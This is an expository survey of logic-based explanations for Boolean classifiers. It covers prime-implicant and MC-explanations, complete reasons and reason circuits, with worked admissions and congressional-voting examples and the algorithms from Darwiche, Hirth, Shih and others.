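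Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) define MC-explanations differently in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, minimizing the number of positive features for negative decisions too. Unlike the mirror-image definition, theirs gives every applicant rejected by the admissions classifier the same explanation, the instance with all four features negative, because a rejected applicant stays rejected after losing their remaining strengths.

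### When the two kinds coincide

In 15 of the 16 rows, the two kinds of explanation select the same features. Only the student with four positive features has PI-explanations that match no MC-explanation. This is an instance of a theorem about monotone classifiers.

A classifier is monotone if turning a feature from negative to positive never turns a positive decision into a negative one. The admissions classifier is monotone, because every positive value in the table of weights adds to the log-odds and every negative value subtracts. Shih and colleagues prove that for a monotone classifier, the MC-explanations of a decision match its shortest PI-explanations one for one. Setting all the features missing from one of these PI-explanations to negative for a positive decision, or to positive for a negative decision, gives the matching MC-explanation.

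The proof for positive decisions starts by showing that a PI-explanation contains no negative literals. Making a negative feature positive can't turn a positive decision negative, so a negative literal is unnecessary. A PI-explanation is therefore a set S of the instance's positive features. Of all the completions of S, the one most likely to get a negative decision has every other feature negative. If that completion is positive, monotonicity makes all the others positive too. So S guarantees the decision exactly when the instance with only S positive gets a positive decision. The smallest sets that guarantee the decision are the shortest PI-explanations, and the smallest sets that give a positive instance on their own are the MC-explanations, so the two are the same. Negative decisions work the same way with the signs reversed.

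The theorem covers only the shortest PI-explanations, so W ∧ F ∧ E and F ∧ E ∧ G have no counterpart for the student with four positive features. It also fails for non-monotone classifiers, because an MC-explanation leaves all the negative features of a positive instance unchanged, and such a classifier's decision may depend on them.

### Computing MC-explanations

Given an OBDD for the classifier, the algorithm for a positive decision has two steps:

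1. Conjoin the diagram with the instance's negative literals. Each edge that would make one of those features positive now leads to "no", so the only positive instances left are those that keep all of these features negative.
2. Minimize. Of the instances that are left, keep those with the fewest positive features.

For a negative decision, the algorithm first swaps the two endpoints of the diagram. It then keeps the positive features fixed and minimizes the number of negative ones.

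The second step takes two passes over the diagram. The first pass works upwards and gives each test the smallest number of positive features needed to get from there to "yes". The "yes" endpoint gets 0 and the "no" endpoint gets infinity. Each test then gets whichever is smaller, the number from its negative branch or 1 plus the number from its positive branch. The second pass cuts every branch that doesn't achieve this minimum.

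With the order W, F, E, G, the OBDD for the admissions classifier has six tests. For the student with four positive features there are no negative literals to conjoin, so the algorithm goes straight to minimizing:

- The test on G gets 1, because G must be positive.
- If W is positive, the test on F gets 1, because its negative branch leads straight to G.
- If W is negative, the test on F gets 3, because F, E and G must all be positive.
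- The test on W gets 2. Its positive branch costs 1 + 1 and its negative branch costs 3.

The second pass cuts the negative branch of W and, below its positive branch, the positive branch of F. The only path left has W positive, F negative and G positive. It skips E, so E counts as negative, and the result is the instance (+ − − +).

Both steps take time linear in the size of the OBDD. The result is itself an OBDD whose positive instances are the MC-explanations, so we can count them without listing them. This speed depends on having the diagram, though. Audemard and colleagues prove that finding even one MC-explanation, in their version, is NP-hard for an uncompiled random forest or neural network. Finding one PI-explanation is also NP-hard for these classifiers, but both tasks are easy for a single decision tree.

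### Computing PI-explanations

The deletion procedure in the first section finds one PI-explanation at a time. To find all of them, Shih and colleagues adapted a recursion that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre published in 1993 for analysing fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure. Coudert and Madre (1994) describe an algorithm whose complexity doesn't depend on the number of prime implicants, and which can handle functions with more than 10^20 of them. This is possible only if the program doesn't list the terms one by one. The recursion that Shih and colleagues use stores them in a decision diagram, where many terms can share the same nodes.

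The recursion removes one feature at a time. Let X be the first feature, and let f₁ and f₀ be what is left of the function f when X is positive and when X is negative. Every prime implicant of f belongs to one of three groups:

- *Terms without X.* These must guarantee f whichever value X has, so they are the prime implicants of f₀ ∧ f₁.
- *Terms with ¬X.* These are the prime implicants of f₀ with ¬X added, except for those already in the first group, which don't need it.
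- *Terms with X.* These are the prime implicants of f₁ with X added, with the same exception.

The algorithm applies the same step to each of the three smaller functions until it runs out of features. In the resulting diagram, each feature has three branches, for "positive", "negative" and "not in the term".

For the admissions classifier, let W be the first feature. The classifier reduces to G ∨ (F ∧ E) when W is positive and to F ∧ E ∧ G when W is negative. Both formulas are true exactly when F ∧ E ∧ G is true, so F ∧ E ∧ G is the only prime implicant without W. It is also the only prime implicant of the function for negative W, so the algorithm drops it there and no term contains ¬W. The function for positive W has two prime implicants, G and F ∧ E, which become W ∧ G and W ∧ F ∧ E.

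This gives the prime implicants for all admitted applicants, but an explanation needs only those that agree with one instance. At each feature, Shih and colleagues' version therefore skips the branch for the value the instance doesn't have. If the applicant has work experience, for example, the algorithm doesn't look for terms with ¬W. They compared the two versions on four datasets, averaging the results over 50 instances.

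| Dataset | Features | Diagram size, all prime implicants | Diagram size, one instance | Size reduction | Seconds, all prime implicants | Seconds, one instance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nltcs | 15 | 432 | 111 | 3.9× | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.4× |
| votes | 16 | 2,144 | 139 | 15.4× | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.0× |
| msnbc | 16 | 5,086 | 446 | 11.4× | 0.07 | 0.02 | 2.6× |
| spect | 22 | 3,130 | 437 | 7.1× | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2.3× |

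Both versions finish in less than a tenth of a second, so at this scale the smaller diagrams matter more than the time saved. The paper gives no bound on how the running time grows with the size of the OBDD, though it does give one for MC-explanations. Darwiche and Hirth later objected that the method can miss sufficient reasons, although it finds all of them for the admissions classifier.

Naive Bayes classifiers turned out not to need compilation. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) find a shortest PI-explanation by sorting the features. In the admissions example, an applicant with four negative features has log-odds of −8.68, and the threshold of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of 0. Turning G positive raises the log-odds by 5.57, W by 5.38, F by 2.23 and E by 1.33. For the student with four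 positive features, we fix features in that order until the log-odds would stay above 0 even if the others were negative. G and W together bring them to about 2.3, so W ∧ G is a shortest explanation. An extension of this method lists all the PI-explanations, with a short delay between one and the next.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also ran the compiler that Shih, Choi and Darwiche's group had developed on 37 naive Bayes classifiers. It compiled nine of them within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the compiler, which accepts only yes/no features, so the researchers had to split each feature with more than two values into several yes/no features. But even for the nine classifiers that compiled, listing all the explanations took 4 to 20 times as long as with the researchers' own sorting method, not counting compilation time. Compilation is easier to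 justify for classifiers with hidden variables, where the features' contributions don't simply add up and the sorting method doesn't apply.

### The congressional voting study

Shih and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation on a real dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Congressional Voting Records*. It covers the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984 and their positions on 16 key votes. The task is to predict from the votes whether a member is a Republican (the positive class) or a Democrat. Shih and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, which was 91.0% accurate, and compiled it into an OBDD with 630 nodes.

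One Republican, whom the classifier identified correctly, had voted yes on seven issues and no on nine. Shih and colleagues found five MC-explanations for this decision, each with three yes-votes. One consists of the votes for a freeze on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and a crime bill. The member could therefore have reversed the other four yes-votes and still been classified as a Republican. The same three votes were the most frequent MC-explanation across all 32,256 possible voting records that the classifier labels Republican. Fewer Republicans in the dataset voted no on these three issues than on any of the others, so the classifier probably treats a no-vote on any of the three as strong evidence that a member is a Democrat.

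The decision has 30 PI-explanations, and even the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of them contains the three yes-votes above and a fourth for a right to sue under the Superfund pollution law. Its five no-votes are on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile and duty-free exports. With these nine votes fixed, the other seven can't change the classification.

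The difference between three votes and nine comes from how the dataset codes votes. A yes counts as positive even on issues where voting yes was typical of Democrats, so the classifier isn't monotone. An MC-explanation keeps all nine of the member's no-votes fixed without listing them, although the decision depends on several of them. If we recode each vote as positive when it points towards the Republicans and negative when it points towards the Democrats, the classifier becomes monotone, because in a naive Bayes classifier each vote always pushes the total in the same direction. By the theorem, this member then has two MC-explanations with nine votes each.

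PI-explanations stay the same under any such recoding because their definition treats a feature's two values alike. Shih and colleagues do suggest a more general MC-explanation, in which the user chooses which values count as "on" and which features to hold fixed. A user who wants to read an MC-explanation as a guarantee has to make these choices carefully.

For "all decisions made by this classifier", Shih and colleagues report 506 PI-explanations:

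| Votes in the explanation | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

"All decisions" probably means the decisions on the members in the dataset. It can't mean the decisions on all 65,536 possible voting records, because every record has at least one PI-explanation and the 506 explanations together apply to at most 29,080 records. An explanation with nine votes leaves seven open, so it applies to 2^7 = 128 records, one with ten votes applies to 64, and so on.

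These explanations are long for a human reader. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that people find longer explanations harder to reason about, and that five features are normally considered enough. The shortest explanation here has nine of the 16 votes in the record. To guarantee the decision, the fixed votes must outweigh all the others even if every one of those goes the other way, which takes many fixed votes when many features carry some weight. Reading all the explanations for one person is harder still, since the Republican's 30 PI-explanations contain at least 298 votes in total.

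## What is the complete reason for a decision?

The complete reason for a decision is the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, a single formula that combines them. The decision about the Republican in the voting study has 30 sufficient reasons, and reading them one by one gives little idea of how they are related. Darwiche and Hirth based the rest of their theory on the complete reason.

Classifier C1 admits Greg for two sufficient reasons, E ∧ ¬F (passed the exam, applied before) and E ∧ W (passed the exam, has work experience). The complete reason is therefore (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ W), or more briefly

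E ∧ (¬F ∨ W)

The short version shows that Greg needed the exam and at least one of his other two strengths. Susan's only sufficient reason is the exam and a good GPA, so her complete reason is E ∧ G.

### Getting the sufficient reasons back

Darwiche and Hirth prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. The original list of sufficient reasons can therefore be recovered even if the formula is rewritten in an equivalent form.

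This would be false for an arbitrary "or" of prime implicants, which can leave some out, as Quine's shortened formulas do. For example, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) omits a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y. The consensus rule finds such missing terms. It takes two terms that contradict each other on one feature, such as Z in one and ¬Z in the other, drops that feature, and joins what is left with "and". By a standard result, applying consensus until nothing new appears, and deleting every term that contains a shorter one, leaves all the prime implicants.

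The terms of a complete reason all come from the same instance. Greg can't both have and lack work experience, so one of his sufficient reasons can't contain W while another contains ¬W, and consensus can't produce any new terms. Each term is minimal, so none contains another. His sufficient reasons are therefore all the prime implicants of the complete reason.

Anyone who has the complete reason, in whatever form, can therefore recover every sufficient reason without going back to the classifier.

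### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision. The word "explaining" matters here. E ∧ (¬F ∨ W) is sufficient for admission, but it isn't necessary for admission, because Susan gets in without satisfying it. What they mean is that the formula can't be made weaker or stronger and still do its job for Greg:

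- If we weaken it to E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W), it still guarantees admission, but it now covers the combination E ∧ G, which isn't true of Greg.
- If we strengthen it to E ∧ W, it is true of Greg and guarantees admission, but it leaves out E ∧ ¬F, which would also have got him in.

The weakened formula in this example is C1 itself, which describes every way of being admitted, including ways that don't apply to Greg. But an applicant who passed the exam, has applied before, has a good GPA and has work experience satisfies all three prime implicants of C1, so the complete reason for admitting that applicant is C1.

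Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, turn this into an alternative definition. The complete reason is the weakest formula that contains only the instance's own literals, is true of the instance and guarantees the decision. The two definitions agree because any formula built from Greg's literals with "and" and "or" can be multiplied out into an "or" of terms. If the formula guarantees admission, so does each term. Each term then contains one of Greg's sufficient reasons, so the formula implies his complete reason.

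### Same decision, different reasons

C1 admits both Greg and Susan, but they have no sufficient reason in common. Darwiche and Hirth show that two instances with the same decision never share a sufficient reason if the second doesn't satisfy the first one's complete reason. A shared sufficient reason would be one of the terms in that complete reason, so the second instance would satisfy the complete reason too.

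Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call two instances congruent if the values they share are enough to guarantee the decision. An instance satisfies Greg's complete reason exactly when it is congruent to Greg. If it satisfies the complete reason, it satisfies one of Greg's sufficient reasons, so the values it shares with him include that reason and guarantee the decision. Conversely, if the shared values guarantee the decision, they must contain one of his sufficient reasons, so the instance satisfies the complete reason.

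The table lists the seven applicants whom C1 admits. All of them passed the exam.

| Applicant | Complete reason | Values shared with Greg | Congruent to Greg? | Congruent to Susan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, ¬F, ¬G, ¬W | E ∧ ¬F | E, ¬F, ¬G | yes | no |
| E, ¬F, ¬G, W (Greg) | E ∧ (¬F ∨ W) | all | yes | no |
| E, ¬F, G, ¬W | E ∧ (¬F ∨ G) | E, ¬F | yes | yes |
| E, ¬F, G, W | E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) | E, ¬F, W | yes | yes |
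| E, F, ¬G, W | E ∧ W | E, ¬G, W | yes | no |
| E, F, G, ¬W (Susan) | E ∧ G | E | no | yes |
| E, F, G, W | E ∧ (G ∨ W) | E, W | yes | yes |

Susan is the only admitted applicant who isn't congruent to Greg. The applicant in the table's last row is congruent to both Greg (through the exam and work experience) and Susan (through the exam and GPA), but Greg and Susan aren't congruent to each other. Being admitted for a common reason is therefore a relation between two applicants that doesn't sort them into groups, and it would be a mistake to divide a classifier's decisions into batches with one reason each.

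Darwiche and Marquis reach the same set of instances by selection. They start with everyone C1 admits and remove anyone whose admission depends on values not shared with Greg. Susan differs from Greg on F, G and W. If her good GPA is replaced with a poor one, C1 rejects her, so she is removed. The applicant in the last row differs from Greg on F and G, and changing either or both doesn't affect the admission, so that applicant stays.

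Their version also covers groups, as long as the classifier makes the same decision for every member. For example, C1 rejects everyone who failed the exam and has applied before, and the complete reason for rejecting this group is ¬E.

### Necessary characteristics

Darwiche and Hirth call each of the instance's literals a characteristic. A characteristic is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason for the decision, or equivalently, if the complete reason implies it. Greg's only necessary characteristic is passing the exam, while Susan has two, the exam and her GPA.

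A decision may have none at all. In the extended version of their paper, Darwiche and Hirth describe a college whose classifier has a fifth feature, R, for coming from a rich hometown. Its formula is

[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

The applicant April has every feature except R. Her complete reason is E ∧ F ∧ (G ∨ W), so E and F are necessary. Robin has all five features, and Robin's admission has five sufficient reasons: E ∧ F ∧ G, E ∧ F ∧ W, E ∧ G ∧ R, E ∧ R ∧ W and G ∧ R ∧ W. No feature appears in every reason, so Robin could lose any one feature and still be admitted.

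With yes/no features, a characteristic is necessary exactly when flipping it alone changes the decision. If flipping it doesn't change the decision, the instance's other values are enough to guarantee the decision, so they contain a sufficient reason that omits the characteristic. Conversely, if some sufficient reason omits the characteristic, that reason still holds after the flip, so the decision stays the same.

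Flipping two necessary characteristics at once is less predictable. Darwiche and Hirth's example is a classifier with the formula

(X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z)

and an instance in which X, Y and Z are all true. The only sufficient reason is X ∧ Y ∧ Z, so all three values are necessary, and flipping any one of them makes the decision negative. But if we flip both X and Y, the decision is positive again, with ¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z as its only sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that this is the only way a decision can survive such a change. If an instance loses at least one necessary characteristic and the decision stays the same, the old and new decisions have no sufficient reason in common.

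Whether the reason has really changed in this example is debatable. The classifier's decision is yes whenever Z is true and X and Y have the same value. If X and Y were the answers to the same question on two forms, a person would probably explain both decisions by saying that the answers match. A complete reason can't express this because it is built only from the values that the instance has, so in this theory a different reason always means different values.

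### "Because" and "even if ... because"

Darwiche and Hirth use complete reasons to give exact meanings to two kinds of statement. The first is "the decision was made because τ", where τ is a term that is true of the instance. This holds if τ is the complete reason, or in other words, if τ is the only sufficient reason. C1 admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has a good GPA. There is no such statement for Greg, who has two sufficient reasons. (The 2020 paper calls a sole sufficient reason the "necessary reason". Since 2022, that term has had a different meaning, which concerns how a decision could change.)

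The second kind of statement is counterfactual and has the form "the decision would stick even if these values were different, because τ". To check it, we flip those values and compute the complete reason for the decision on the new instance. The statement holds if that complete reason is τ and τ is also true of the original instance. Both instances then get the same decision, because τ is true of both and guarantees that decision.

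Suppose Susan also comes from a rich hometown and applies to a college with a more generous classifier, C2 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R). She gets in with two sufficient reasons, E ∧ G and E ∧ R, so we can't explain the decision with a plain "because". If her GPA were poor, only E ∧ R would be left. She would get in even if she had a poor GPA, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

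Another applicant, Jackie, failed the exam, has applied before, has a poor GPA and has work experience. C1 rejects her, and would do so even if she had a good GPA, because she failed the exam.

These statements can recover some of what the plain "because" leaves out. Two apply to Greg. He would get in even without work experience, because he passed the exam and has applied before. He would also get in even as a first-time applicant, because he passed the exam and has work experience.

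### Does this match ordinary use?

In ordinary English, "because" is much less strict. Most people would accept that Greg got in because he passed the exam, although passing it does not by itself guarantee admission under C1. They would likewise accept that Susan got in because of her GPA. We often cite one important factor and take the rest for granted, whereas Darwiche and Hirth use "because" only when they list everything needed to guarantee the decision.

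One older analysis, *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations for Decision Making* (2013), is closer to the looser usage. It uses the failure of a new breakfast cereal as an example and gives a test for whether a single factor caused it. The factor must belong to a minimal set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the failure, and no such set without the factor may have been present. This is almost the definition of a necessary characteristic. By this standard, the exam caused Greg's admission, but his work experience did not.

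Cases with several sufficient reasons are harder, and philosophers disagree about them too. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer considers two rocks that hit a window at the same moment, either of which would have shattered it alone. He argues that each throw is a cause. If the same holds for classifiers, Greg's work experience and his earlier application are both causes of his admission, and refusing to say that he was admitted "because" of either one leaves out something true.

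On the other hand, there is a good case for the strict definition. McHugh (2023), in *Exhaustification in the semantics of ‘cause’ and ‘because’*, argues that we interpret "because" by comparing what would happen with the cause to what would happen without it. Susan's explanation passes both parts of this test. She is certain to get in with the exam and the GPA, and she would be rejected if she lost either one. When the features are yes/no, every "because" statement that meets Darwiche and Hirth's definition also passes, since each literal in a sole sufficient reason is necessary. "Greg got in because he passed the exam and has work experience" fails the second part, because he would still get in without work experience. An applicant who heard that sentence might reasonably but wrongly conclude that Greg needed the work experience.

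Allowing only terms after the word "because" seems harder to defend. Darwiche and Hirth break this rule themselves when they write that Greg was admitted because he passed the exam and satisfied one of two additional requirements. That sentence is good English, and it states his complete reason. But the reason contains an "or", so their definition doesn't allow it. If we let "because" introduce any complete reason, every decision has a "because" statement, and Susan's stays the same.

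The "even if" statements have the same problem. One applicant has applied before, passed the exam, and has a good GPA and work experience. Under the definition, we can't say that this applicant would get in even with a poor GPA because of the exam and work experience, though the statement sounds right. The statement fails because, with a poor GPA, the applicant would have the same features as Greg, who has two sufficient reasons.

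### Complete reasons as proofs

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished between proving that something is true and explaining why it is true. Francesca Poggiolesi built a proof system for such explanations, and *Explaining with Reasons* (Hill and Poggiolesi, 2025) shows that a version of it produces exactly the sufficient reasons for a decision.

In this explanatory calculus, the premises of every rule are the reasons the conclusion is true. A conjunction is true because of its two parts. A disjunction with one true part is true because of that part, on the condition that the other part is false, and the proof lists such conditions. The rules also apply to connectives deep inside a formula. For Greg, splitting the "or" inside C1 gives E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ W and E ∧ G. The last is false of him, so it becomes a condition. The first two split into single literals, and collecting these on the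 way back gives his two sufficient reasons.

The method also finds hidden terms. For (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), with all three features true, splitting from the inside produces the part Z ∨ ¬Z. This part is true for every instance, so it contributes no literals, and the method finds X ∧ Y as well as X ∧ Z.

Hill and Poggiolesi see the agreement between two such different traditions as a sign of a deep connection. The conditions and the deep rules come from the earlier philosophical work, but part of the agreement is by construction, because Hill and Poggiolesi also had to fix the order in which the rules apply and delete every set of literals that contains a smaller one. The calculus can also be an inefficient way to compute reasons. The complexity of the formula limits the height of a proof, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the height.

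## How can the complete reason be computed without listing every sufficient reason?

The obvious way to compute a complete reason is to list all the sufficient reasons and join them with "or". This can take far too long. Suppose a classifier has 40 yes/no features, arranged in 20 pairs, and answers "yes" if at least one feature in every pair is positive:

(A₁ ∨ B₁) ∧ (A₂ ∨ B₂) ∧ … ∧ (A₂₀ ∨ B₂₀)

If all 40 features are positive, a sufficient reason contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2^20 sufficient reasons, more than a million. Yet the complete reason is the formula above, which has 40 literals. Darwiche and Hirth showed how to compute a compact form of the complete reason directly from a compiled classifier, in time linear in that classifier's size.

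### Decision-DNNF circuits

A negation normal form (NNF) circuit consists of and-gates and or-gates whose inputs are literals, the constants 0 and 1, or other gates. Negation occurs only in the literals. Several gates can use the same smaller circuit as an input, so a circuit can be much smaller than the same formula written out in full.

A Decision-DNNF circuit is an NNF circuit with two restrictions:

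- *And-gates.* The inputs of an and-gate share no features.
- *Or-gates.* Every or-gate branches on one feature. It has the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), where μ and ν are smaller circuits. If X is positive, the output is that of μ, and if X is negative, it is that of ν.

Every OBDD is easy to rewrite in this form. A test on X becomes an or-gate, with the positive branch as μ and the negative branch as ν. Decision-DNNF circuits are more flexible than OBDDs because they can test features in different orders on different paths and use an and-gate to split a problem into independent parts. Programs such as C2D and D4 produce them from formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF is an "and" of clauses, and a clause, such as ¬F ∨ G ∨ W, is an "or" of literals.

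### Consensus and filtering

Suppose we have a Decision-DNNF circuit for a classifier and an instance that gets a positive decision. Darwiche and Hirth apply two operations to the circuit:

1. *Consensus.* Apply the consensus rule to every or-gate, so that (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν) gets the third input μ ∧ ν.
2. *Filtering.* Replace every literal that isn't true of the instance with 0.

They call the result a reason circuit. It computes the complete reason for the decision.

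The formula (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y) from the previous section is already a Decision-DNNF circuit, with one or-gate that branches on Z. Take the instance in which X, Y and Z are all positive. Consensus gives

(Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Y)

Filtering then replaces ¬Z with 0, which leaves (Z ∧ X) ∨ (X ∧ Y), or more briefly X ∧ (Z ∨ Y). Its prime implicants are X ∧ Z and X ∧ Y, the two sufficient reasons for the decision.

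Consensus never changes the circuit's output, since one of the two original inputs is already true whenever μ and ν are both true. It is still needed before filtering, because filtering alone removes the part with ¬Z and leaves only Z ∧ X. The reason X ∧ Y is then lost, because the original circuit covers it in two halves, one for positive Z and one for negative Z, and filtering deletes the second.

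The same thing happens with Greg, whom classifier C1 admits. After consensus and filtering, every or-gate simplifies to

μ ∧ (ℓ ∨ ν)

where ℓ is the instance's own literal for the feature, μ is the branch that the instance takes and ν is the other branch. In words, the branch taken must hold, and the other branch must hold too unless the instance keeps the value ℓ. Greg is the instance E ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬G ∧ W. Working upwards through the OBDD for C1, we get:

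- Test on W: Greg's branch is 1 and the other is 0, which gives 1 ∧ (W ∨ 0) = W.
- Test on G: Greg's branch leads to the test on W and the other is 1, which gives W ∧ (¬G ∨ 1) = W.
- Test on F: Greg's branch is 1 and the other leads to the test on G, which gives 1 ∧ (¬F ∨ W) = ¬F ∨ W.
- Test on E: Greg's branch leads to the test on F and the other is 0, which gives (¬F ∨ W) ∧ (E ∨ 0) = E ∧ (¬F ∨ W).

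This is Greg's complete reason. Filtering alone would have kept only E ∧ ¬F, the path Greg follows through the diagram, and would have left his work experience out of the explanation.

### Why the method is correct

We need to show that the reason circuit has exactly the sufficient reasons as its prime implicants. Darwiche and Hirth's proof has three parts.

Any term that guarantees that the reason circuit outputs 1 also guarantees the decision. This is because filtering changes some inputs to 0, which can't change the output from 0 to 1 in a circuit made only of and-gates and or-gates.

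*It keeps every part of the instance that guarantees the decision.* The proof works upwards from the inputs. Let τ be a set of the instance's literals that guarantees a gate of the original circuit. If the gate is an and-gate, its inputs share no features, so τ splits into separate pieces, one guaranteeing each input. If the gate is an or-gate, τ may contain the instance's literal ℓ for the feature on which the gate branches. The rest of τ then guarantees the branch μ, so τ guarantees ℓ ∧ μ, which survives filtering. If τ doesn't mention the feature, it must guarantee the gate for both values of the feature, so it guarantees both μ and ν. It therefore guarantees μ ∧ ν, the input that consensus added, which the proof needs for this case.

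After filtering, the only literals left in the circuit are the instance's own. Adding any other literal to a term can't help make the output 1, so the circuit's prime implicants, which are minimal, contain only literals from the instance.

### Questions with quick answers

For NNF circuits in general, even deciding whether any instance satisfies the circuit is NP-complete. This is hard because one input to an and-gate may require X while another requires ¬X. This conflict can't occur in a reason circuit, because the instance being explained has only one value for each feature. The reason circuit is therefore monotone (no feature appears in it both positively and negatively), even if the classifier isn't.

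We can check whether a monotone circuit is satisfiable by setting all its literals to 1 and computing the output once, and whether it is true for every instance by setting them all to 0. Many questions about a decision reduce to checks of this kind. In the table, n is the size of the reason circuit, m is the number of features and |τ| is the number of literals in the term τ. The running times are from Darwiche and Hirth.

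| Question | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Is the characteristic ℓ necessary? | Set ℓ to 0 and the other literals to 1. It is necessary if the output is 0. | O(n) |
| Which characteristics are necessary? | Repeat this for every feature. | O(n·m) |
| Is there only one sufficient reason? | Set the necessary characteristics to 1 and the other literals to 0. There is only one if the output is 1. | O(n·m) |
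| Was the decision made "because τ"? | Check that τ alone makes the output 1 and that every literal in τ is necessary. | O(n·\|τ\|) |
| Would it stick "even if" some values were different, "because τ"? | Flip the values, build the reason circuit for the new instance and do the same check. | O(n·\|τ\|) |
| Does the decision depend on protected features? | Set the protected literals to 0 and the others to 1. It does if the output is 0. | O(n) |

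Protected features are those that should not influence the decision, such as gender. Suppose work experience is protected. Greg's complete reason, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), is still 1 when W is 0 and the other literals are 1, so his admission doesn't depend on his work experience. If F and W are both protected, ¬F and W are both 0 and the complete reason becomes 0. His admission does depend on the two features together, since C1 would reject a first-time applicant with Greg's exam result and GPA but no work experience.

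None of these checks lists any sufficient reasons. For the classifier with 20 pairs of features, each check needs only a few passes over a small circuit, although the decision has more than a million sufficient reasons.

A reason circuit can still be large. The OBDD for the congressional voting classifier has 630 nodes, so at two gates per node, the reason circuit for one decision could have about 1,260 gates. For the Republican with 30 sufficient reasons, a plain list might well be shorter. Reason circuits are mainly useful for programs to query, and a person would usually want to see the answers instead of the circuit.

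### Listing the sufficient reasons is still hard

Darwiche and Hirth also give an algorithm that lists all the sufficient reasons. It works upwards through the circuit, combines the terms found for the inputs of each gate, and deletes any term that contains a shorter one. It stores each result, so it processes each gate only once. If there are a million sufficient reasons, any algorithm that lists them all has to write down a million terms.

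But the algorithm can also be slow when the final list is short. Suppose we add a feature Z to the classifier with 20 pairs, so that a "yes" requires all 40 other features to be positive if Z is positive, but only one from each pair if Z is negative. For the instance with all 41 features positive, the only sufficient reason is the 40 paired features, which guarantee a "yes" whatever Z is. Before reaching this single term, the algorithm lists more than a million terms for the branch where Z is negative.

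De Colnet and Marquis (2023) explain in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* that this problem doesn't arise if we want all the prime implicants of a classifier instead of those that fit one instance. A gate has at least as many prime implicants as any one of its inputs, so the intermediate lists are never longer than the final one. The total time is polynomial in the combined size of the circuit and the list. They also give an algorithm that produces any k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit, so a user can stop after a few.

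For sufficient reasons, they give evidence that no algorithm has a similar guarantee, even if the classifier is an OBDD or a decision tree. Such an algorithm could also list all the minimal transversals of a collection of sets, which are the minimal sets that share at least one element with every set in the collection. When they wrote, it was a long-standing open question whether this can be done in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Oddly, asking for only the terms that are true of one instance seems to make listing harder. The deletion procedure still finds a single sufficient reason easily.

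### Both classes need a circuit

The two operations above apply to the classifier's circuit when the decision is positive. When it is negative, Darwiche and Hirth apply them to a circuit for the classifier's negation, so they require Decision-DNNF circuits for both the classifier and its negation.

Negating an OBDD takes almost no computation, because we only need to swap its two endpoints. For example, C1 rejects Jackie, the instance ¬E ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬G ∧ W. If we swap the endpoints and work upwards as we did for Greg, the tests on W, G and F all give 0. The test on E gives 1 ∧ (¬E ∨ 0) = ¬E, which is the complete reason for rejecting her.

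Other Decision-DNNF circuits are harder to negate. Negating an and-gate produces an or-gate that usually doesn't branch on a single feature, so the result is no longer a Decision-DNNF circuit. A user may have to compile the classifier twice, and the second circuit may be larger than the first.

### Did the 2018 algorithm miss sufficient reasons?

Darwiche and Hirth presented their method partly as a fix for the 2018 algorithm for listing sufficient reasons, which they say is incomplete because it builds on algorithms for prime implicant covers. A cover is a set of prime implicants whose "or" is equivalent to the formula, so it may leave out some prime implicants, as Quine's shortened formulas do. Their example is again (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) with all three features positive, where the two terms form a cover that omits the prime implicant X ∧ Y.

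We can check this by running the recursion that Shih and colleagues printed. If it starts with Z, what remains of the formula is X for positive Z and Y for negative Z:

- *Terms without Z.* The "and" of the two remainders is X ∧ Y, which has only one sufficient reason, X ∧ Y itself.
- *Terms with Z.* The remainder for positive Z has one sufficient reason, X. This isn't among the terms already found, so the algorithm adds Z to it and gets X ∧ Z.
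- *Terms with ¬Z.* The algorithm skips these, because the instance has Z.

It returns both sufficient reasons, and it also does so if it starts with X or Y. De Colnet and Marquis state essentially the same recursion and prove that it gives all the sufficient reasons of any yes/no classifier. The two versions differ only in how they drop unnecessary literals. In theirs, a term doesn't need Z if it also guarantees the remainder for negative Z, while in the 2018 version, a term doesn't need Z if it is already in the group without Z. These conditions are equivalent because a term that is minimal for one remainder and guarantees the other is also minimal for both together, so it is already in that group.

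The objection therefore seems to be wrong about the algorithm as printed. It may come from a footnote in which Shih and colleagues say that the algorithms they build on compute covers. One of the papers they cite there, by Shin-ichi Minato, is about "prime-irredundant covers", which contain no term that the others make unnecessary. An algorithm that computes such a cover would leave out X ∧ Y. But the printed recursion finds the set of all prime implicants, which is also a cover. The objection could still apply to the program used in the 2018 experiments if that program differed from the printed version.

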